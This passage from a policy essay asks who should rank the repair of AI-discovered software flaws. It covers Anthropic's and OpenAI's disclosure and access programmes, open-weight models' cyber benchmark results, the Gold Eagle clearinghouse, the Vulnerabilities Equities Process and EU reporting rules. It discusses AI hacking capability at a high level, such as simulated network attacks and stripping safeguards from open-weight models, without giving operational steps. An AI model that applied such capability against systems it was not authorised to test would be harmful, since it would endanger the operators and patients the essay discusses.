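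Anthropic justifies the shorter deadlines by saying it is seeing more cases in which other people independently find the same flaws. A 90-day delay made sense when a flaw would probably stay private for months and people had to write every fix by hand. AI models can now help with fixes, and a maintainer who takes 90 days may be leaving users exposed to attackers who already know about the flaw.

The argument is sound for software that people can repair and update quickly. For other software, a shorter deadline could make things worse, because publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker before some operators can fix it. Anthropic recognises this and says it will agree on a timetable with the vendor if a flaw affects software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure. But the vendor then negotiates on behalf of its customers, whose interests can differ from its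 own. A vendor may want more time to avoid embarrassment, while a water utility would rather know at once so that it can disconnect the affected machine.

The company has also extended its own deadline. In November 2026 it disclosed that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after 90 days, and that it was giving their maintainers another 30 days. This may well have been right, since publishing them on time could have helped attackers. But operators of the affected software had been relying on a deadline that had already passed, and they couldn't object to the extension because the announcement didn't name the projects.

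OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is looser about time, since the company does not commit to strict deadlines. OpenAI keeps its reports private by default and usually publishes only if the vendor or maintainer explicitly agrees. It may publish without consent for reasons including evidence of attacks, a maintainer who doesn't respond or is unlikely to act, and a need to protect the public. It may also tell government agencies such as CISA without the maintainer's consent.

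Maintainers therefore have more control over timing with OpenAI than with Anthropic if they cooperate, and less if they disagree with the company. Anthropic usually treats a serious disagreement about severity or patching as a reason to defer, while OpenAI says it may publish anyway. Both approaches carry risks for operators. Without a deadline, a slow vendor can leave customers exposed for a long time without their knowledge, but with one, the details may come out before customers are ready.

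OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, and alerts its own staff if it does. Any responsible company would do this, but it lets OpenAI start protecting itself before other operators are told. The policy ends with a statement that it does not create a contract or "confer rights", and that nobody should rely on it. Maintainers' influence therefore depends on company policy at OpenAI, as it does at Anthropic, which also reserves the right to adjust deadlines.

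### Wide access as an alternative to appeal

Some people in the industry would avoid the need for appeals by giving defenders the scanning tools. A hospital that can scan its own records program doesn't need to persuade Anthropic to scan it. OpenAI has said it wants to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was moving from restricting what its models could do to verifying who was using them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations.

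OpenAI still decides who qualifies for its scheme, Daybreak, which is open to businesses and security practitioners that pass its checks. Applicants have to provide extra identification and explain how they will use the models in their work, according to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*. According to its help page, they may examine only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A hospital could meet that condition for a program it runs. In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers and kept its new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the more advanced model went to the higher tier.

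Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its ordinary public models block most cybersecurity work, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, but vetted users can now apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, sets out the conditions:

| Tier | Main purpose | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
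|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws and responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | 2 weeks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems | Organisations | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most such operators. Under the guide, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the guide describes no review by anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. With verified access, an organization might therefore dispute who may use the scanner instead of appealing the company's choice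 of whose code to scan. A dispute over access is easier for an applicant to win because, unlike the hospital in the queue, it knows about the decision and can send better evidence.

No company controls who can use an open-weight model, since anyone can download it and run it privately. By the summer of 2026, open-weight models were not far behind the restricted ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by a Chinese company in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

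The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws and taking programs apart, and from simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind closed models. A full run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either of the two Claude models AISI used for comparison.

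AISI warned against concluding from these results that open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April. But the next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came close on at least one test. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, had trained it specifically for cyber tasks, so the score may overstate its ability on unfamiliar software.

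*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before releasing it to everyone under a permissive licence, a much shorter head start than the months Glasswing's members have had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with such cybersecurity skills. An essay in Lawfare draws the opposite lesson. It calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on strengthening the systems that attackers might target.

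Even if the essay is right that restrictions will eventually fail, a delay of four to seven months has some value because defenders can fix thousands of flaws in that time. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or prevent people from removing its safeguards. The delay helps organisations with access more than those without it, so the choice of members matters more if the head start is short.

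Access to the models would also not fully replace appeal. A hospital that found a flaw itself would no longer need standing with the finder, but it would still have no way to make the maintainer put its report first. If forty clinics scan the same program, its maintainer may receive forty reports of the same flaw, along with any false alarms the models produce. Anthropic's ledger of findings already marks more than 1,600 as duplicates, according to VulnCheck. Wide access could therefore delay patches even if it made scans available sooner.

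A hospital with a capable model could write its own patch for an open-source program, but it would have to test the patch and add it again to each new version until the maintainer adopted the change. The hospital usually couldn't write its own patch for closed software.

### Mussington's objection and the small operator

David Mussington led infrastructure security at CISA from 2021 to 2024. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he argues that "Project Glasswing protects the protected". He says that giving better tools only to the strong widens the gap between them and the weak. The launch partners were all American and already had some of the best defences in the world. Small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals had no place in the programme, even though they run physical systems that hostile states want to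 disrupt.

He adds that keeping Mythos from the public would do little to protect these operators. In research published in April, a system of cooperating AI agents built around a mid-range open-weight model found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Two of the flaws were critical, and Google confirmed all ten. Mussington argues that attackers can therefore get much of what Mythos offers from freely available parts, while small operators lack the staff to build the defensive equivalent.

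The best reply is that a company can protect small operators without admitting them to the programme. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Any clinic that uses Firefox could get those fixes by installing an update, without needing a security team to find the flaws. If the first 50 places had gone to rural hospitals, the hospitals would probably have found some of the same flaws and then waited for Mozilla to fix them. For common software, choosing large vendors was sound, and the criticism that it "protects the protected" is unfair.

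The reply does not work for software that large vendors don't make. A rural water utility may depend on a controller from a small manufacturer, and fixing flaws in Firefox will not make that controller safer. Mussington sees industrial systems as the area where defenders still have time. He reports that the leading models complete an average of only 1.3 of the seven steps in realistic attacks on these systems, because they have little knowledge of the specialised equipment. He expects attackers to close that gap eventually.

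Both companies have since done something about his complaint, although neither has said it was responding to him. Anthropic's June expansion brought in organisations from power, water and healthcare, but the estimate of 100 million people affected suggests that most were large or supplied many others. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support to protect essential services. In October, Anthropic (2026) started a programme to give defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks models, threat research and on-site engineers. It acknowledged that these defenders are severely short of resources and that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

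A small operator probably couldn't use the tools by itself. Defense Access is available on ordinary paid plans, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. But an organisation has to confirm that its staff use more than a password to log in, and that at least every seven days it replaces the keys its programs use to reach the model. From 15 December 2026, it will also need a login method that fake websites can't capture, and it will have to give up long-lived keys. These are sensible precautions for a tool that can find ways into other people's systems, but they would take up the time of a hospital's only IT worker before the first scan.

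After that, somebody has to decide which findings are real, persuade a vendor to fix them, and test each patch on machines that patients depend on. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see this later work as the real bottleneck. A model can help with much of it. Anthropic's public models can already sort security alerts and suggest fixes for known problems without special approval. But a model can't arrange for the hospital to take its records system offline for an hour.

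Small operators would probably gain more if someone else used the tools for them. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved security firm can run Claude for its customers and give them finished work that its own staff have checked. A group of rural hospitals could share one such firm, which would also get a vendor's attention more easily than any single hospital would. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that Anthropic has enlisted 11 firms to help defenders of industrial systems. Mussington himself would use the federal agencies responsible for each sector, because they already deal with small operators.

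Help of this kind is much scarcer than access to a model. An AI company can add another thousand users fairly easily, but it can't send engineers to every rural water utility in the United States. Someone again has to set priorities, this time by choosing which utilities get a visit. At present the companies do, and a utility that is left out has no more standing to contest the choice than a hospital whose flaw is number 2,100 in the queue.

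### Schneier's objection to unverifiable claims

The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a blog post of 8 June (Schneier, 2026), that Mythos had found many flaws and that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and saw Anthropic's refusal to release details as a big problem. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

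One of his readers, Chris Drake, pointed out that Schneier couldn't know this last claim was true without the data he said was missing. That is fair, and Schneier's post offers no comparison of models to support the claim. But Drake's objection doesn't answer Schneier's complaint about trust. Without the data, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is right or wrong, and the burden of proof is heavier for a company that wants the final say over priorities than for a blogger.

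Anthropic had already said in May that it was withholding details because publishing them before users had installed the patches would put those users at risk. It explained the small number of patches by saying that most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers were overloaded. The deadline explanation was reasonable in May but has weakened, because Anthropic disclosed that by November some serious flaws had been waiting for more than 90 days. Maintainers were in fact overloaded, and this now looks like the main cause of the small number of patches.

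Outsiders have since checked part of the record. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck searched public advisories and code changes and counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Anthropic's own ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Garrity found evidence that attackers had exploited two of the 442. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, given curl's rejections and the number of entries Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

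Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this audit with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism holds, while some relies on a reading that the figures don't support. The criticism about duplicates seems to be one of the weaker ones, because a duplicate is often a real flaw that somebody else reported first. It wastes effort but doesn't make the 94.2% figure wrong. Curl's rejections don't contradict the figure either, because it covers findings that people had reviewed, whereas OSS Scanner sends its reports without human review to projects that have agreed to receive them. The small number of fixes is harder to dismiss. The ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between 8 September and 2 November, but only 15 fixes.

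This argument was possible because Anthropic publishes a ledger for open-source software. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can't measure the rest of Glasswing, since partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find flaws in their own products and patch them quietly. That unmeasured part is large. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 flaws verified under Glasswing by October, over three times the number of candidates on the public dashboard. Customers of those partners can't tell how long a partner took to fix a flaw, or whether it fixed its most profitable products first.

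Anthropic and its partners could keep unpatched flaws secret and still publish how long flaws of each severity wait for a patch, with separate figures for hospital software, industrial controllers and consumer products. An attacker might learn from these figures that clinic software tends to wait the longest, but that risk is small compared with the risk of releasing technical details. Clinics would learn it too, and could use it as evidence to challenge the priority rule.

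## The view that governments should set the order

Some people think governments should decide which software flaws are fixed first, because protecting hospitals, power and water is usually a government's job. Voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike, whereas a company answers to its owners. Somebody also has to choose when a bank and a rural hospital both want their software repaired first, and neither an AI company nor a volunteer maintainer has any public authority to decide that cancelled operations matter more than delayed payments.

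Governments also know things that companies don't. Intelligence agencies may learn which industries a hostile state plans to attack. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August 2026 that such knowledge could help developers decide what to patch first.

The weak point in this argument is the link between voters and any particular ranking. Software patches rarely decide elections, and voters can't judge a ranking they never see. The case for government control is therefore much stronger if officials publish their criteria and answer objections. In 2026 the United States set up a scheme that shows how far its government has done this.

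### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, a body that collects reports of software flaws from many sources, ranks them and coordinates their repair. The Treasury had to work with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered.

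The order requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models "where appropriate". This could help a hospital protect itself, but it gives the hospital no say in the clearinghouse's ranking. Under Section 5(c), nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government. Executive orders usually contain such a clause, so it isn't a sign of particular hostility to appeals.

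The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. According to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), it had already begun to take in and prioritize flaws from across industries. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

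Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone can submit one. Gold Eagle's software checks the reports and removes duplicates, and those that meet CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

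Officials have described the ranking only in outline. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyze and prioritize reports before passing them to CERT/CC, the institute's coordination team. A White House official told The Record that engineers from industry and government would do the triage. Both accounts could be true if software does the first sort and people do the rest. But neither gives the criteria, so a hospital can't tell whether danger to patients counts. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt, who said that defenders would need to see how the models rank severity and who takes part.

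The administration didn't name the participating companies at the launch, although Anthropic had said it would join. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, is also involved. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, it promised to pass on useful information and told its members that they could apply by email to participate directly. A small water utility therefore has some chance of taking part, or at least of hearing from a participant.

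Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* describes its job as consolidating findings, prioritizing the critical ones and coordinating repairs. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists questions the launch left open, including how the programme would choose software to test, how long participants would keep findings to themselves, and whether developers or operators would commit to writing or installing patches.

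Neither the order nor the launch statement describes a way to challenge a ranking. A hospital could send evidence about a flaw through VINCE, and a sensible analyst would read it, but the hospital would have no right to demand an answer.

A hospital might also worry that the Treasury is in charge. The order gives the Department of Health and Human Services no part in forming the clearinghouse, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke at the launch about safeguarding financial institutions. The Treasury was a practical choice because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But if the appeal of government is that it can weigh a hospital's needs fairly against a bank's, the banks' own department is an odd choice to lead.

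### Experts' doubts and the first months

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, doubts that any central body can set the right order. In the firm's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that a clearinghouse can't set one patch order that is always right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Each knows its own systems and what would happen if they failed.

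Each organization should decide the order in which it installs patches. A hospital knows better than an official in Washington which of its machines keep patients alive. The case for letting each organization decide is weaker for the earlier steps, such as reviewing reports of flaws. Those reports wait in one queue that the hospital shares with the bank, so the two can't each set their own order. Somebody has to choose for both, and a government has a better claim to do that than a company does.

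Gold Eagle may not have the staff or money to do the work. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. The publication reported that submissions could wait for weeks or months without more funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for clearinghouse funding for the 2027 financial year. Even a well-staffed clearinghouse might only shift the delay to the repair stage. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster that coordination doesn't create the engineers or maintenance time that repairs need, and that federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines.

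A central database of unpatched flaws would also be a target for theft. Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot" for attackers, who could break into it instead of a thousand organisations.

Other critics see no need for a new public body. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the firm Corridor, said that the private sector was doing well and that the government should restaff CISA if it wanted a larger role. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) goes further and describes the clearinghouse as a vehicle for expanding state control over AI. Its best evidence is an earlier federal system for sharing data about cyber threats. Participation fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024, to 18 federal and 87 other participants, and a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. That system circulated signs of attacks rather than getting unknown flaws repaired, so Gold Eagle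 needn't fail in the same way. But its record shows that a voluntary scheme can come to depend on very few contributors, whose software would then get most of the attention.

Small operators may have the most to gain if it works. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing could "level the playing field" for local governments and others that can't find flaws themselves. Moussouris also saw value in a clearinghouse that confirmed findings before passing them to maintainers, then sent the fixes to everyone affected. She advised the government to measure repair times from the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

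By the autumn, the reporting platform and the law that Gold Eagle relied on were both still unsettled. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reported that CISA was switching to a new, more automated platform, VINCE-NT. The law, which dates from 2015, protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. A White House official had said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, noted on 3 September that the law would expire at the end of the month unless Congress acted.

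On 4 October President Trump announced another body, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. By then, a hospital that wanted to object to federal priorities would have had trouble telling which body to contact.

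### Deadlines that bind, and flaws that NIST leaves aside

Federal civilian agencies must follow a government ranking of software flaws. CISA's June directive, which ranks flaws by four technical tests, cut the shortest deadline for a fix to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. Under the older rules, agencies typically had three weeks to fix a flaw that attackers were already using. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on Tuesday 27 October, agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The flaws could let attackers take over government servers without a password.

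The directive doesn't bind hospitals. A CISA official told AFCEA that the agency has authority only over civilian agencies in the federal executive branch, though it encourages everyone else to follow the directive. Government purchasing extends the directive's reach a little. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making rules that match the directive mandatory by 7 December 2026, so a hospital that rents the same service as a federal agency should benefit from the faster repairs.

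Outsiders can influence one of the directive's four tests, which is whether CISA lists the flaw as already exploited. The Record reports that researchers and organisations can nominate additions to the list by form or email if they supply evidence of an attack. A successful nomination can shorten the deadline for every civilian agency that runs the software. Nominations are useful for correcting a factual mistake, but a clinic can't make one until somebody has been attacked, and they don't let anyone argue that the four tests are the wrong ones.

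The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another federal body, decides which flaws get a full public analysis in its National Vulnerability Database. In April 2026, it announced that it could no longer add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every entry. It now prioritizes flaws that are on CISA's exploited list, in software that the federal government uses, or in a defined class of critical software. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for analysis.

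NIST had to ration the work, and it published its criteria, which Gold Eagle has not done. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a flaw it has left aside, and NIST will consider the request as its resources allow. The hospital in the example could do this once the flaw in its records program had a public entry. A program that only forty clinics use could easily miss all three categories unless a federal agency also runs it. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA chose to end its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September. A shorter list of urgent flaws is probably more useful to federal agencies with their own analysts, but operators outside the government's priorities have less official information to work with.

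### Reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union relies on mandatory reporting. Since 11 September 2026 (*Policy Pulse*, 2026), its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to the EU agency ENISA.

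Makers must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. This puts a legal duty on makers to warn a hospital, which neither Gold Eagle nor the companies' policies do. However, the duty applies only once attacks begin, and the Act doesn't specify which of their other flaws makers should fix first. It also excludes most medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, so an infusion pump and a volunteer-run records program could both fall outside it.

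In October 2023, before the reporting rule became law, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that it would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws, which they could misuse for spying. The final text lets a national team delay passing a report on for security reasons. This reduces the risk of leaks, but not the risk that a government receiving the reports will use the flaws itself.

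### Governments that also exploit flaws

The main objection to letting governments set the order is that they may have a conflict of interest. A government that spies on foreign computers needs unfixed flaws, so an official who ranks repairs may have colleagues who would prefer that some repairs never happen. AI worsens this conflict because the models that find flaws for defenders can also find them for spies. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes growing tension between defence and spying as both the United States and China acquire such tools.

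English hospitals have already been harmed by a software flaw that a government kept secret. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before its tool for exploiting it leaked. The leak let criminals and hostile states use the flaw, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so the trusts and the health service's leaders share the blame. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw at the start, they would have had years to install the patch.

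The United States settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it for their own use. "Equities" are the agencies' interests in the outcome. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree, they discuss it, and a review board decides, by vote if necessary.

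Ten bodies sit on the board:

- the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce
- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Central Intelligence Agency.

The Department of Health and Human Services isn't a permanent member, although the charter lets other agencies take part when they can show an interest. There are no members from software companies, hospitals or the public. The board weighs four kinds of consideration:

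| Consideration | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product, and would they install a patch? |
| Intelligence, policing and military operations | How useful is the flaw, and is there another way to get the same result? |
| Commerce | Would keeping it harm relations with industry if the secret came out? |
| Foreign relations | Would it harm relations with other countries? |

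These questions are sensible, and the first counts in favour of patients. But considering how widely people use a product again puts the rural clinic at a disadvantage. A flaw in software with few users does less damage if it leaks, so the case for disclosing it is weaker.

An agency that disagrees with the board can appeal to the National Security Council, and each year the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret. The government evidently thinks that secret decisions about flaws can be open to challenge from within the government.

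The government has serious reasons for keeping outsiders away. Unpatched flaws help agencies watch hostile states, terrorists and criminals, and a target that learned of a flaw could quickly fix it. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that passed through its own review. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure doesn't measure how dangerous the other flaws were, and it covered only products made or used in the United States.

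In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that this process must change because AI will discover a flood of flaws, and their subtitle refers to moving beyond it. Daniel's view carries some weight because he oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Their argument is plausible on volume alone, since a board that can spend days on one flaw would struggle with thousands. The case for keeping a flaw secret also depends on nobody else finding it soon, and Anthropic's experience suggests that others are becoming more likely to do so. If that trend continues, a secret flaw will protect Americans for a shorter time and expose them to more attackers.

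Gold Eagle brings the two kinds of work closer together, since the NSA helps with the clearinghouse and also runs the secretariat for the equities process, which handles flaws the government may keep. Bradbury reports in *CISA launches security bug reporting program* that when CISA set up an earlier reporting scheme in 2020, it promised not to send the flaws it collected into that process. The White House's launch statement for Gold Eagle contains no such promise. The government would give up little by making one if it does not intend to use the clearinghouse to find weapons, and finders would have more reason to trust it.

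### The June withdrawal order and the secret testing framework

Voters are supposed to be able to hold a government to account for decisions like these. The US government's control of access to AI models is a recent test of whether they can, because access determines who can search for flaws.

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide how capable a model had to be to count as covered. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section creating this arrangement authorises compulsory licensing.

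Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Record reports that the administration cited security worries and later relaxed the order. The models were available again on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

The government had a case for acting quickly because, given what Mythos could do, a hostile state might have got what it needed for an attack before a public hearing could be held. But the decision also took the tools away from defenders. The Internet Governance Project quotes security experts who called it dangerous to do that "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing. Anthropic complied and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair,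 clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic could talk to the officials responsible, but a hospital whose security firm had been using one of the models had no similar access. The episode lasted 19 days, far too short for an election to correct anything. The order changed, so some kind of pressure may have worked. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the government had fixed a mistake, won concessions or changed its mind.

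The voluntary framework hasn't made this easier. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Some of that secrecy follows from the executive order, which classifies the test and promises to protect developers' confidential information. Both measures are reasonable, since a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and a rival could learn from details of an unreleased model. But those reasons don't justify withholding how officials choose trusted partners, how long a decision takes or whether a rejected organisation can ask for a review, because officials could publish those rules without helping an attacker.

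When Congress considered formalising the federal vulnerability-tracking programme, officials also warned that rigid rules could limit its ability to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That is a fair concern about writing deadlines and scoring formulas into law, because the number of new flaws has more than doubled in a year. But it is a poor reason for refusing to explain decisions, since officials would still be free to change later decisions if they had to explain each one.

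On this evidence, government control alone doesn't bring much accountability. The parts of the American system that outsiders can influence, CISA's list of exploited flaws and NIST's database, have published criteria and an address for requests. Gold Eagle and the testing framework also come from an elected government, but they have neither. Whether a court could review such priorities depends on administrative law.

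### Users in other countries

Even a perfectly accountable government answers only to its own voters, while people in other countries often use the same software. If American officials ranked the flaw in DHIS2, the health ministries' platform, as a low priority, most of the patients affected would live abroad and have no vote in American elections.

Executive Order 14409 describes its policy as "America First" cybersecurity. Anyone, including a foreign ministry, can send a report through VINCE, and the order gives neither a foreign ministry nor an American hospital any enforceable rights. But the ministry lacks the informal influence that the hospital can get through its senator or industry body. When the Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's models in June, defenders abroad depended on a decision by officials they had no way to remove.

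Foreign users do get some protection as a side effect. A patch for a widely used program usually works everywhere, so a Kenyan hospital benefits when the US government gets a flaw in Windows fixed. The EU's reporting rules may also help people outside Europe if a maker warns all its customers at once. These benefits are smallest for software used mainly in poorer countries.

Governments could agree on shared priorities, and they already cooperate on procedure. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that American agencies issued joint guidance on coordinated disclosure with British, Dutch and Japanese bodies on 15 July 2026. But the guidance concerns how organisations should handle reports of flaws, and comes from four wealthy countries. A health ministry elsewhere would still need to persuade one of those governments to take up its case,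 or find a maintainer willing to listen.

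## The view that those who bear the risk should be able to contest the order

Some philosophers think people should be able to challenge a decision because of what it does to them, whatever their nationality and whether or not they understand the code. On this view, a foreign health ministry whose software is waiting to be fixed in an American queue should have a say in the order. Having patients to protect is enough, even though the ministry has no vote in American elections.

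The view applies well to software flaws because those who choose the order are seldom harmed by a bad choice. If a finder ranks a flaw in clinic software too low and criminals exploit it, the clinic's patients lose their appointments and perhaps their privacy, while the finder loses very little. Philosophers disagree, though, about which effects give people a claim to contest a decision and how strong that claim is.

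### A say for everyone a decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl applied the idea to governments. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Roman law and note that most contributors to the book they edited extend it to companies and other organisations. Besides a vote, this influence could be a right to speak at a meeting or a rule that makes decision-makers review the effects on outsiders. A right to challenge an AI system's ranking would also count.

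The hard part is working out whom a decision affects. Suppose reviewers have time for one more flaw and must choose between software used by clinics and a controller used by water utilities. Their decision changes the position only of the group whose software they choose. If "affected" means "changed by the decision", only that group had a right to take part, so nobody could know who was entitled to take part until the decision had been made.

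The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out this paradox in 2007. His solution was to include everyone whom any of the available options could affect, and Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that no other reading of the principle is coherent. But the reviewers could have spent the hour on any other program, or on something other than software, so this solution would also include everyone those choices could affect. Goodin admitted that it was impractical. According to a blogger's 2021 notes on his article, he suggested that international law could instead compensate outsiders for the effects of decisions they had no part in.

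Goodin's conclusion is less far-fetched than it sounds when applied to a queue of software flaws. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates. Each of those reviews could have gone to one of the other 31,590, so each choice of what to review could have affected anyone who depended on a program in the queue.

Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading makes the principle useless for its original purpose, which was to settle who should take part in a decision. If the whole world can't vote on something, it doesn't follow that a country should vote on it rather than a town. He also worries about including too many people, because a million people with nothing at stake could outvote a thousand whose lives depend on the result. Goodin had replied that people with no stake would vote at random, so their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz answers that people also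 vote on prejudice and mistaken ideas of their own interests.

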